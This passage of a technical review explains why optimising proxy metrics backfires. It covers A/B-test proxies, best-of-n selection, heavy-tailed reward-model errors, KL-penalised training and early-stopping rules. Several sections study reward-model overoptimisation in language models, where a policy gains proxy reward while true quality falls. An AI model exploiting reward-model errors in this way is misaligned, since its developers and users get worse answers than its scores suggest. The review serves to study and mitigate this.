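Instead of estimating the covariance, a firm can estimate how much the true outcome would have gained if a given rule had decided all its past tests. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. A simple rule might launch a change whenever its estimated effect on clicks is positive. If the analyst uses the same users to apply the rule and to measure the gain in purchases, noise again biases the result, and its expected value is proportional to the true covariance plus 2Ω/M. In the example with 2,000 users per group, a rule that reduces purchases would appear to increase them.

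Their solution is to split the users in each test. The rule chooses a version using some of the users, and the analyst measures that version's true outcome among the others. The expected result is then proportional to the true covariance alone, so it has the right sign. It is slightly too small because the rule has fewer users to choose with, but dividing the users into more parts and holding out each in turn reduces this bias. Unlike the plain correlation, this method improves with more tests of the same size.

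They applied it to 123 Netflix tests to compare the company's existing proxy with a new one. A rule that launched the version with the highest gain on the new proxy, provided that either proxy showed a significant gain, would have increased the total gain in the true metric by about 33%. The evidence for an improvement was moderate, with a p-value between 0.07 and 0.09 depending on the number of parts in the split. Netflix adopted the rule. Without splitting, it had looked far better than a stricter rule that required a significant gain on the new proxy itself, but with splitting the two were about equally good.

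### When the noise helps to rank proxies

A firm with dozens of candidate proxies mainly wants to know which is best, and Provenzano argues that subtracting the noise can make this choice worse. Suppose the true covariance with the outcome is 1.0 for proxy A and 0.8 for proxy B, and noise adds 1.0 to A's estimate and 0.4 to B's. A leads by 2.0 to 1.2 without correction, and by 1.0 to 0.8 with an exact correction. Both rankings are right, but the correction shrinks the lead from 0.8 to 0.2, while the uncertainty from having a limited number of tests stays the same. The corrected ranking would need sixteen times as many tests to be equally reliable.

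This works only because the better proxy also has the larger noise term. If noise added 0.4 for A and 1.0 for B, the uncorrected ranking would wrongly put B ahead of A, 1.8 to 1.4, and more tests would only make that ranking look more certain.

In Provenzano's archive of 262 tests, the better proxies tended to have more shared noise, as the rank correlation of 0.65 mentioned earlier suggests. He then simulated similar archives in which he knew the true ranking of the 69 candidates. The uncorrected correlation put a random pair of candidates in the right order 82% of the time. A slope computed with Bibaut and colleagues' subtraction did so 73% of the time, and a more aggressive correction did so 64% of the time. The best method corrected for the noise in the proxy but not for the shared noise, and it ordered 85% of pairs correctly. When he removed the shared noise from the simulations, the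 uncorrected correlation fell to 60%, below the slope's 72%.

He also ranked the candidates on half of the real tests and checked how much launching by each proxy would have gained in the other half. The methods ranked in roughly the order the simulation predicted, though no single difference from the uncorrected correlation was statistically significant. The archive comes from one company, and its outcome measure was extremely noisy. Only about 10% of the variation in the estimated effects on the goal came from true differences between tests, compared with more than 97% in Bibaut and colleagues' simulation. When Provenzano raised this share to 60% in one version of his simulation, the subtraction overtook the uncorrected correlation with 262 tests. In another version, it did so only at about 95%.

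Keeping the noise is therefore better if the tests measure the outcome poorly and proxies that correlate more strongly with the outcome among users also tend to track it better across tests. The firm should subtract the noise if the correlations among users are uninformative or misleading about how the proxies rank across tests, or if it has many tests that measure the outcome well.

However, ranking the candidates does not show whether any of them has the right sign. All 69 candidates in Provenzano's archive had a positive estimated relationship with the goal, even when he estimated the two effects on separate customers, so the archive contained no obviously reversed proxy. A firm that suspects a reversal has to remove the noise, either by subtracting it or by splitting users. Provenzano also splits customers when he evaluates decisions. Without that split, the uncorrected correlation's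 score on the real tests rose from 0.25 to 0.56.

### Blending the proxy with the true outcome

Sometimes a test does measure the true outcome, but too imprecisely to decide anything. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes deciding such tests by a weighted average of the estimated effects on the proxy and on the true outcome. For reasonably large tests, the best weights are approximately proportional to

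[Σ + (1 + z²)·(2/M)·Ω]⁻¹ Γ.

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the true effects on the two metrics, Ω is now the covariance matrix of the metrics among users, and z is the threshold for significance. Γ lists the covariance of each metric's true effect with the true effect on the outcome. As M grows, the noise term disappears and, because Γ is a column of Σ, all the weight moves to the true outcome. The method drops any metric whose weight would be negative, so it drops the misaligned proxy in the worked example if the firm has estimated the covariances correctly.

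Chou's simulations also show why a firm shouldn't rely on an imperfect proxy in large tests. When a change affects the proxy but not the true outcome, a larger test is more likely to detect the proxy effect. If that effect is positive, the firm launches a useless change. With the values in Chou's simulation and a true correlation of 0.8, about 28% of such changes would pass with 1,000 users per group and 45% with 20,000. A test based on the true outcome would pass 5% of them at either size.

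At Netflix, Chou applied the method to 15 tests with 50 changed versions, using clicks as the proxy and plays as the true outcome. About 60% of the versions had a significant effect on clicks and 25% on plays. The two effects were strongly positively correlated, even when he estimated them on separate users. The best blend of the two metrics put all the weight on clicks when each group had fewer than about two million users, 52% at five million, and only about 10% at 25 million. By his calculations, at every test size in the data, the blend would do better than either metric alone, and clicks alone would do better than plays alone. A noisy true outcome can therefore be less useful for decisions than a good proxy, though it is still worth including.

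### How common reversals are

The paper by Sigerson and colleagues, published in August 2026, came out of a one-day workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants did not consider it a common problem for an effect to change sign between the short run and the long run. They thought the published literature probably overstates reversals, because reversals are more interesting to write about. Microsoft researchers had similarly reported in 2012 that they could not find any experiment in which a significant effect in one direction later became significant in the other.

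The most systematic evidence the workshop paper cites is from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*. They compared 1,098 versions with their controls across 200 Netflix tests, using the first 14 days of a metric to predict its average over 63 days. The prediction and the full measurement led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. None of the predictions would have led Netflix to launch a version that was significantly harmful over 63 days.

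These figures are less reassuring than they look. The full measurement found no significant effect for about 79% of the versions, so always predicting "no significant effect" would have agreed with it 79% of the time. The predictions were significant for about 13.5% of the versions, or roughly 150. Even if all of these had been positive, finding no harmful launches among them would be compatible with a true rate of harmful launches of up to about 2%. The 14 days are also part of the 63 and come from the same users, so the two measurements share both real behaviour and noise. Predicting a marketplace's purchases from clicks is harder. Workshop participants also warned that an early reading of the outcome can work poorly when the outcome is rare, such as a travel booking.

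The participants named three kinds of change for which reversals are more common. One is a change to the quality or relevance of content, as in these cases from the workshop paper:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher than in the control group after a year |
| Facebook used fewer quality signals in ranking for some users | Impressions rose by about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity was lower after two years |
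| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was higher than in the comparison group after three months |

The others are aggressive attempts to make money from online game players and some pricing experiments. The attempts in games raise revenue until players leave. In pricing experiments at Airbnb, for example, bias related to the number of days between booking and stay can give short-run and long-run effects opposite signs.

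Despite these exceptions, engagement may be a good guide to many changes. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), based on an earlier workshop, found strong evidence that ranking content by predicted engagement keeps more users on a platform. It also found that adding measures of quality can keep even more. A correlation across all of a firm's past tests can hide the cases where engagement is a poor guide, such as clickbait, so the relevant sample is past tests of similar changes. Workshop participants likewise warned against applying a proxy learned from notification tests to tests of ranking.

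The consensus of practitioners is reasonable evidence that most product changes do not reverse within a few months, because practitioners have seen many uneventful tests that nobody published. It is weaker evidence about slower losses, because they can only have noticed reversals in tests that ran long enough, and most tests last a few weeks at most. Sigerson and colleagues note that teams usually end tests with very large effects early, whether good or bad, and reserve long tests for the most important changes. A change that raises clicks and slowly drives users away might pass a two-week test and then go to everyone, leaving no control group to reveal the loss. The participants agreed that systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time is scarce.

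The evidence also comes from changes that people designed, often with some idea of what users would like. One participant described what can happen when a team designs for the proxy instead. Past tests might show that engagement after seven days predicts engagement after sixty, so the team starts sending a notification every seven days. The notifications raise seven-day engagement without the interest that used to accompany it. A bandit algorithm trained on seven-day engagement would favour the same schedule if that schedule were one of its options, so reversals may be more common among the options an algorithm selects than among the changes in a firm's archive.

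## Strong selection: correlations that fail among the highest scores

A marketplace with five messages can try each of them many times. It could instead have a language model write a hundred drafts, predict the clicks for each, and send only the one with the highest prediction. This is best-of-n selection, which OpenAI describes as perhaps the simplest way to optimise a proxy. Language-model developers also use it when they sample n answers to a question, score each with a reward model and return the highest-scoring answer.

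As the number of candidates, n, grows, the choice depends more on candidates that are rare in ordinary records. With n = 100, the winner comes from the top 1% of possible scores 63% of the time. A correlation over all candidates mostly describes the other 99%, so it can be high even if the top scorers have bad true outcomes.

### Disappointment without harm

Strong selection does no damage in the simplest case, where the proxy and the true outcome are jointly normal with a positive correlation r. If both are measured in standard deviations from their averages, a candidate with score s has an expected outcome of r·s. The highest score among 100 candidates is about 2.5 on average, so the candidate with that score has an expected outcome of 2.5r, which is 1.25 standard deviations better than a random choice when r = 0.5. The expected gain is 0.77 with 10 candidates and 1.93 with 10,000, so adding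 candidates always helps, but by less and less.

The correlation still weakens among the highest scores. A correlation of 0.5 across all candidates falls to 0.18 among the top 1% by score, because their scores are close together while their outcomes vary nearly as much as those of the whole group. A weak correlation among the best candidates therefore does not prove that selection has gone too far.

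The chooser should still expect to be disappointed, because the option with the highest score is usually worth less than its score suggests. If the proxy is the true outcome plus independent noise, a correlation of 0.5 means that the noise has three times the variance of the outcome. The best of 100 options then appears to be five of the outcome's standard deviations above average, but its expected gain is only 1.25 standard deviations. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. In its simplest example, three alternatives are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate is right on average with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who trusts it should expect to be disappointed by that amount.

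The curse weakens as the differences between alternatives grow. In a 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler report an expected disappointment of 0.54, revised from 0.22, when neighbouring alternatives differ by 1. The chooser then picks the best alternative 73% of the time. When neighbouring alternatives differ by 3, the expected disappointment is 0.07 and the chooser picks the best one 98% of the time.

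Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates by Bayesian methods, which they call disciplined skepticism. With normal distributions, this shrinks each estimate towards a common average, as described in the first section. The adjustment corrects the chooser's expectations but doesn't change the choice if all estimates are equally noisy.

### How heavy tails change the result

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use a formula that separates the useful part of a proxy from the rest. Let Q(u) be the average true outcome of candidates at score percentile u, where u runs from 0 to 1. The expected outcome of best-of-n selection is

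V(n) = ∫ Q(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹ du, integrated from 0 to 1.

V is a weighted average of Q, and the weight moves towards u = 1 as n grows. Gui and colleagues prove that V can fall as n increases only if Q falls somewhere, and that V never has more turning points than Q. In the normal case with a positive correlation, Q always increases, so V does too.

Whether Q starts to fall near the highest scores depends partly on how often extreme discrepancies occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. If two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a very large sum, usually one of them is extreme and the other is ordinary. A candidate's enormous score may then come entirely from the discrepancy.

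El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a proxy equal to the goal plus an independent discrepancy. They keep only the candidates in the top share α of proxy scores and examine how the correlation between proxy and goal changes as α shrinks. They call the result a weak Goodhart's law if this correlation approaches zero, and a strong one if it becomes negative.

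Suppose the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the discrepancy is exponential with mean s. A candidate with goal g passes a threshold m above 1 with probability exp(−(m − g)/s). Raising the threshold by one unit multiplies every candidate's chance of passing by exp(−1/s), so the mix of goals among those that pass stays the same. Their average goal is higher than the population's, but stricter selection neither raises nor lowers it, and the correlation between proxy and goal among them is zero.

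If the chance that the discrepancy exceeds x falls as a power law, in proportion to 1/x^2.5, a candidate with a goal of 1 is 5.7 times as likely to pass a threshold of 2 as one with a goal of 0. It is only 1.3 times as likely to pass a threshold of 10, and less than 3% more likely to pass a threshold of 100. As selection becomes stricter, the average goal of the selected candidates first rises and then falls back towards 0.5, its value under random choice.

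The correlation among the survivors turns negative because a power-law discrepancy that exceeds a large value tends to exceed it by a lot. In this example, survivors with goal value g exceed the threshold m by (m − g)/1.5 on average. Survivors with lower goal values needed larger discrepancies to pass, so they have higher scores on average.

In this model, heavy tails can eliminate the gains from moderate selection, but they cannot make the result worse on average than a random pick unless the discrepancy depends on the goal. When the two are independent, a higher goal value never lowers a candidate's probability of passing a threshold, so the average goal value among those who pass is at least the population average. The same holds for best-of-n selection, because its weights are a mixture of such thresholds.

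El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a cautious rule of thumb that selecting a share of candidates smaller than √(1/r² − 1) may be counterproductive. With a correlation r of 0.9, this means keeping at least about half the candidates, and with 0.99, about 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is this strict because it allows for unfavourable tails. With normal errors, even a correlation of 0.5 supports choosing the best of 10,000. Even when the discrepancy follows a power law, the correlation among the top candidates approaches 1 if the goal follows a power law with a heavier tail.

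The decline may also begin beyond the tested range. Gui and colleagues simulated errors from Student's t-distribution, whose tails become lighter as its degrees of freedom increase. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the true outcome peaked and fell before n = 512 at all six correlations they tried. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at n = 512, even though their theory implies that it eventually returns to the average.

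### When the discrepancy depends on the goal

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and also track the average goal. They call the law benign if the correlation goes to zero while the goal still rises to its maximum, as in the normal case. It is weak if the average goal stays below some level short of the maximum, and strong if the goal falls to its minimum. This definition of "strong" is stricter than the 2024 paper's, so the power-law example above, in which the goal returns to its average, is strong in the 2024 paper but only weak here.

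They find that dependence between the goal and the discrepancy matters little if the two are jointly normal and the goal has the larger variance. Goodhart's law then remains benign, meaning that the goal still rises with the score, and the covariance only changes how fast. Dependence is much more damaging in their other case, where the goal is exponential with mean 1 and low values of the goal occur with large discrepancies.

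In one version of this case, a candidate with goal g has a discrepancy above x with probability exp(−g(x² − 1)), for any x of at least 1. Averaged over the goal's density, exp(−g), this probability is 1/x², a power law. Among candidates whose discrepancy exceeds x, the goal's density is proportional to exp(−g)·exp(−g(x² − 1)) = exp(−g·x²), so the goal is exponentially distributed with mean 1/x². Large discrepancies therefore come almost entirely from candidates with goals near zero.

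The proxy adds the goal to the discrepancy, so a high goal also helps a candidate pass. Working out the averages for this version gives:

| Proxy score above | Share of candidates | Average goal |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 100% | 1 |
| 4 | 13% | 1.8 |
| 6 | 3.6% | 1.2 |
| 7 | 2.3% | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 0.0025 |

Someone who tested the proxy by keeping the top 13% of scores would find that the average goal value nearly doubled, but keeping only the top 1% would reduce it to less than half the average from random choice.

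Majka and El-Mhamdi stress the surprising result that a discrepancy with a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster as the threshold rises. This is true at a given threshold, but a lighter tail also means that fewer candidates pass. Under very strict selection, the average goal approaches the share of candidates selected whatever the tail's exponent, as in the last row of the table. A lighter tail is therefore no worse for a chooser who always keeps the same small share.

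Gui and colleagues prove that even normal errors, which lack heavy tails, can make best-of-n selection worse than random choice if the error variance is largest for candidates with poor outcomes. A wide distribution produces extreme scores far more often than a narrow one, and at high enough scores this outweighs any advantage the narrow one has in its average. In one of their simulations where selection failed, the proxy still had a rank accuracy of 0.83.

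Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, apply the same idea to questions with right and wrong answers. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose the scores of correct answers are normal with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and those of incorrect answers have a lower mean μ₂ but a larger standard deviation σ₂. The best incorrect answer catches up at roughly

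n* = exp[(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²)].

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.4, n* is about 23. If the larger standard deviation is 1.2, n* is about 270,000. The formula is only approximate, especially for small n, but the two values differ by a factor of roughly 10,000. A standard test of reward models would hardly detect this difference. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the reward model would score the correct one higher 72% of the time in the first case and 74% in the second.

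### KL divergence and rare high scores

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually try to limit the damage by keeping the trained policy close to the base policy, the model's behaviour before this training. They measure the distance between them by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x)·log(P(x)/Q(x)), summed over all possible outputs x.

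KL divergence is zero if the distributions P and Q are identical, and large if P often produces outputs that are very rare under Q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. KL divergence can also measure the optimisation pressure from different methods on a common scale. Best-of-n selection has a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n from the distribution it samples, which is 3.6 nats for n = 100 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. OpenAI reports that in settings such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

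The usual training objective for a policy π with base policy π₀ is

average proxy reward − λ·KL(π‖π₀),

where a larger λ holds the policy closer to the base. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail completely. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policy has an average proxy reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes.

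The proof constructs a policy that occasionally produces an extremely high-scoring output and otherwise behaves like the base policy. Suppose the base policy's chance of a score above t is 1/t³. A new policy copies the base 99% of the time and produces outputs that score above 1,000 the other 1% of the time. The base would produce such an output once in a billion times. The change raises the average score by about 15 points, with a KL divergence from the base of 0.15 nats. If the new policy instead produces scores above a million, once in every 100,000 outputs, the average rises by the same 15 points but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats.

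The construction works because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of an output's rarity, which under a power law grows much more slowly than the score. If the chance of a score above t were exp(−t), the same construction would add 10 points to the score and about 10 nats to the penalty at either threshold. Chi-squared divergence, which a later section covers, penalises such rare, extreme departures much more heavily.

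Meanwhile, the true reward barely changes. Kwa and colleagues show that if the true reward is light-tailed under the base policy, its average must approach the base policy's average as the KL divergence goes to zero. They call this outcome, in which the proxy rises sharply but the policy is no more useful than before, catastrophic Goodhart. By contrast, if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, reducing λ towards zero makes the true reward grow without bound.

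The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that these policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. A bounded reward would rule them out. Best-of-n selection is less exposed because it can multiply the probability of any output by at most n. With n = 100, an output that the base model produces once in a billion samples appears at most once in ten million. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-n avoids the severe form of the problem for a broad class of reward distributions. Best-of-n can still lose its earlier gains, as the examples with power-law discrepancies showed.

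### Are real reward errors heavy-tailed?

The limited evidence suggests that reward models do not usually have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 answers from the chat model Llama 7B-chat, and the scores were approximately normally distributed. A smaller reward model also gave approximately normal scores to 30,000 strings of random tokens, though Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched directly for high-scoring strings. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, a very small gain for 13 nats of KL divergence from the original model.

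These tests measure the tail of the score, which is only indirect evidence about the tail of the error. They also cover two fairly small reward models, and a stronger search might find higher scores.

Independence between error and true reward is harder to defend. OpenAI researchers had found that the true reward falls after enough optimisation, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues suggest dependence as the explanation. In their example, the true reward is normally distributed with variance 1. The proxy is exact except for outputs with a true reward between −1 and 1, where it has normal errors with variance 4. The proxy is right on average at every level of true reward, but extremely high scores come almost entirely from outputs whose true reward is at most 1, because only those outputs have large errors.

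Yano and colleagues found signs of such dependence in real scores. They used several leading reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. When that happens and scores are normally distributed, strong enough selection favours incorrect answers.

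How soon this causes harm varies by task. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was better than average. All six exceptions were in code generation. With one reward model, correctness was highest when choosing the better-scoring of two programs, and choosing from 32 lowered it by 5.9 percentage points. With three others, any selection reduced correctness, by between 8 and 17 points when choosing from 32.

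Simple ranking accuracy predicted these failures almost as well as a test of the top scores did, so ordinary evaluations can help detect the problem. A measure of how far the top scores spread out, which can be calculated without knowing the true outcomes, did worse than guessing. The shape of the score distribution is not enough to tell whether the highest scores belong to good or bad answers.

Errors could also become more extreme once a system affects its surroundings. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm whose users come to prefer what they have already seen, and used a proxy that underestimated this tendency. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the proxy score and the true score had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest proxy score had a true score of 986, while the best available true score was 56,539. They present the simulation as an illustration,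 not as evidence about real platforms.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) go further in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, arguing that the strong form is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. They reason that developers cannot write down the true goal, so they cannot know the tail of the discrepancy or find the breaking point in advance. The claim about the breaking point agrees with Gui and colleagues' proof that no finite set of candidates can guarantee improvement beyond its own size. But not knowing the tail is not evidence that it is heavy, and the measurements so far suggest that dependence is the more immediate danger.

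### Three possible answers

In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026), a bounded reward and only three possible answers are enough to produce the whole pattern. The true outcome is acceptability, the chance that an answer is acceptable. The reward gives 60% of its weight to acceptability and 40% to a spurious feature.

| Answer | Base probability | Acceptability | Reward |
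|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Under the base policy, reward and acceptability correlate at +0.88, because answers 1 and 2 make up 98% of the output and the reward ranks them correctly. If all three answers counted equally, the correlation would be zero.

The policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀·exp(reward/λ). Optimisation pressure is therefore 1/λ, which plays the same role as β in the earlier section on covariance. Gans shows that acceptability must eventually fall below its starting value. Calculating the averages along the way gives the full path, with the correlation in the last column taken over the answers that the policy produces at that pressure:

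| Pressure (1/λ) | Share of answer 3 | Average reward | Average acceptability | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 | +0.88 |
| 10 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 | +0.70 |
| 29 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 | about 0 |
| 50 | 10% | 0.622 | 0.850 | −0.80 |
| 100 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 | −1.00 |
| 200 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 | −1.00 |
| Limit | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 | – |

At first, the policy mainly shifts probability from answer 2 to answer 1, which raises both average reward and average acceptability. Once answer 2 has nearly disappeared, the policy can gain more reward only by replacing answer 1 with answer 3. Each replacement adds 0.02 to the reward and subtracts 0.5 from acceptability. Average acceptability falls below its starting value at a pressure of about 121.

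The covariance rule from the earlier section holds at every pressure, so average acceptability changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward under the current policy. The correlation therefore changes sign at the peak, when average acceptability stops rising and starts to fall. A developer who kept measuring the true acceptability of the model's latest answers could notice this turning point, but the correlation in the original records would remain +0.88.

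Best-of-n selection fails sooner in this example because it returns answer 3 whenever the sample contains it. Average acceptability is 0.4 + 0.5·0.98ⁿ − 0.3·0.49ⁿ, which peaks at 0.844 with four candidates and is below the base policy's 0.743 from 19 candidates onwards. With 100 candidates, 87% of samples contain answer 3, and average acceptability is 0.47.

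## Many-step problems: why the true reward first rises and then falls

In the three-answer example, average acceptability rose and then fell as optimisation pressure increased. The same can happen when each choice affects later situations, for example when today's push message determines whether a user still allows notifications next month. Karwowski and colleagues explain the pattern geometrically by treating every policy as a point in a shape with flat sides.

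### Policies as points in a polytope

For state s and action a, a policy's occupancy measure (the discounted frequency mentioned in the first section) is

η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ·P(state s and action a at step t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The policy earns R(s, a) whenever it takes action a in state s, so its expected return is

J = Σ η(s, a)·R(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

This is the dot product of two lists of numbers, η and R. The policy and the environment determine η, and R is the reward. Replacing clicks with purchases as the reward changes R but not η.

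In a possible occupancy measure, no entry is negative, and the discounted visits to each state equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the discounted flow into it. These conditions are all linear, so the possible measures form a convex polytope, such as a polygon or a cube. Its corners correspond to deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. Each of its sides corresponds to policies that never take one particular action in one particular state. With |S| states and |A| actions, the polytope has |S|·(|A| − 1) dimensions. Two states with two actions each give a quadrilateral, and the three-answer example, which has only one state, gives a triangle.

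Inside the polytope, each reward has a direction in which its return rises fastest. Karwowski and colleagues measure the distance between two rewards as the angle between these directions, after removing any part of each reward that adds the same amount to every policy's return. At zero degrees, the two rewards rank all policies identically, and at 180 degrees they rank them in reverse. The cosine of the angle is the correlation between the two returns over policies spread equally in all directions, which makes it a kind of option-level correlation with policies as the options.

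### Where the path bends

Suppose a marketplace's users are receptive on half of all days and busy on the other half, regardless of what messages it sends. A hundred messages sent on receptive days bring 20 clicks and 2 additional purchases. A hundred messages sent on busy days bring 10 clicks but lose 1 purchase, because the interruption puts off people who would have bought.

A policy is then a point in a square, with the share of receptive days on which it sends a message on the horizontal axis and the share of busy days on the vertical axis. Clicks rise fastest in the direction two steps right and one step up, and purchases in the direction two steps right and one step down. The angle between these two directions is 53 degrees, so the correlation across policies is +0.6. Training starts in the middle of the square and always moves in the direction that raises clicks fastest (steepest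 ascent). The table gives the results per hundred days of each kind.

| Point on the path | Receptive days with a message | Busy days with a message | Clicks | Additional purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 15 | 0.5 |
| Bend | 100% | 75% | 27.5 | 1.25 |
| End | 100% | 100% | 30 | 1 |

At first the policy adds two messages on receptive days for each one it adds on busy days, so purchases rise. When the path reaches the right side of the square, every receptive day has a message, and the policy can get more clicks only by sending more messages on busy days. The path then turns straight up, and purchases fall. It never goes near the best policy, which sends messages only on receptive days and would bring 2 additional purchases.

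If the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees and training starts inside the polytope, steepest ascent on the proxy always raises the true reward at first. Once the path reaches a side, it follows that side in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. The true reward can fall in that direction, but only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy's direction and a line perpendicular to the side. In the square, that second angle is 27 degrees, so a true reward 20 degrees away from clicks would have kept rising after the bend.

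A larger problem has many sides, and the true reward may start to fall at any bend in the path. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases along the path. Late in training, the path is therefore often nearly perpendicular to the proxy's direction, so even a true reward fairly close to the proxy can fall. They use this to explain why the risk grows with optimisation pressure.

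Their own example has two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. These are the rewards at each step:

| State and action | True reward | Near proxy | Far proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 0, action 0 | 0.170 | 0.248 | 0.325 |
| State 0, action 1 | 0.228 | 0.196 | 0.165 |
| State 1, action 0 | 0.538 | 0.467 | 0.396 |
| State 1, action 1 | 0.064 | 0.089 | 0.114 |

The near proxy is halfway between the true reward and the far proxy, so it makes the smaller angle with the true reward. (The paper's text swaps the two angles.) In the picture, the four deterministic policies are the corners of a quadrilateral, and training starts inside it, from a policy that acts at random. Training on the true reward or the near proxy leads to the lower-left corner. Training on the far proxy first moves towards the left side, then turns and follows that side to the upper-left corner. The true reward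 rises until the turn and then falls.

The policies at both corners take action 0 in state 1, where all three rewards strongly favour it. They differ in state 0, where the far proxy gives almost twice as much for action 0 as for action 1, but the true reward gives more for action 1. As in the square, training first makes the change that both rewards favour, which leaves only the change that the proxy favours and the true reward does not.

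### How often the true reward falls

Karwowski and colleagues looked for such drops in four kinds of simulated environment: square grids with a goal in each of two corners, grids with a cliff that the agent might slip over, environments with random transition probabilities, and branching trees. The random environments had up to 512 states, and discount factors ranged from 0.5 to 0.99. In each environment, the researchers drew two rewards at random, for example with values between 0 and 1 for final states and between −1 and 0 for all others. One was the true reward, and the proxies were ten mixtures of the two with increasing amounts of the other.

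They then trained policies on each proxy with varying amounts of deliberate randomness, where less randomness meant more optimisation pressure. In 19.3% of 30,400 data points, the true reward was lower at the highest pressure than at some lower pressure. Drops tended to be larger at wider angles, as expected from the geometry, while the number of states made no clear difference.

The 19.3% comes from random rewards that weren't designed for any task, so it doesn't estimate how often real proxies fail. Designers choose a proxy because it resembles their goal, which may make the angle smaller than in a random pair. But they also tend to leave out whatever is hard to measure, a bias that random rewards don't have. The figure also depends on the mixtures used, since a larger share of proxies close to the true reward would have lowered it. It may include some proxies that did harm from the start,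 because the researchers' measure (the highest true reward along the way minus the final one) is positive for those too.

The drops were also mostly small. In follow-up runs, mainly in random environments, the average drop was between about 0.5% and 3% of the difference between the best and worst policies, counting runs without a drop as zero.

### Stopping before the fall

If the chooser knows that the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy, it can stop training before any such reward could fall. The rule of Karwowski and colleagues is to stop at the first step for which

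(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved in the polytope) < sin(θ)·(length of the proxy's direction vector).

To see why, let φ be the angle between the step and the proxy's direction. The true reward's direction could be as much as φ + θ away from the step. If this angle exceeds 90 degrees, some possible true reward falls. The angle exceeds 90 degrees exactly when cos(φ) < sin(θ), where cos(φ) is the proxy's gain per unit of distance divided by the length of the proxy's vector.

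In the square, moving straight up raises clicks at 45% of the fastest possible rate. The rule therefore stops at the bend if θ is more than 27 degrees, and the marketplace keeps its 1.25 purchases. But if a hundred messages on busy days had in fact gained half a purchase, and the marketplace still knew only that the angle was at most 53 degrees, it would stop at the same point and miss out on 0.125 purchases.

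If θ is a valid upper bound, the rule guarantees that the true reward never falls along the path. If the proxy's gain per unit of distance also never increases, the policy at which training stops has the best worst-case true return of any on the path. In the experiments, the rule prevented a drop in every case, but it often gave up a lot of true reward:

| Environment | Average true reward lost | Median |
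|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 21% | 9% |
| Grids | 30% | 21% |
| Grids with a safe path | 41% | 37% |
| Cliffs | 44% | 43% |

Even in runs where the true reward would have dropped, stopping early often lost more true reward than it saved. A line fitted to those runs implies that the loss equalled the saving only when the drop would have been about a fifth of the difference between the best and worst policies. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the method for cases where avoiding a drop is essential. They also outline a less wasteful version, in which training pauses at the stopping point for a more resource-intensive evaluation of the true reward. The evaluation gives a better proxy and a smaller θ, and training continues. If θ shrinks to zero, this procedure ends at the best policy under the true reward.

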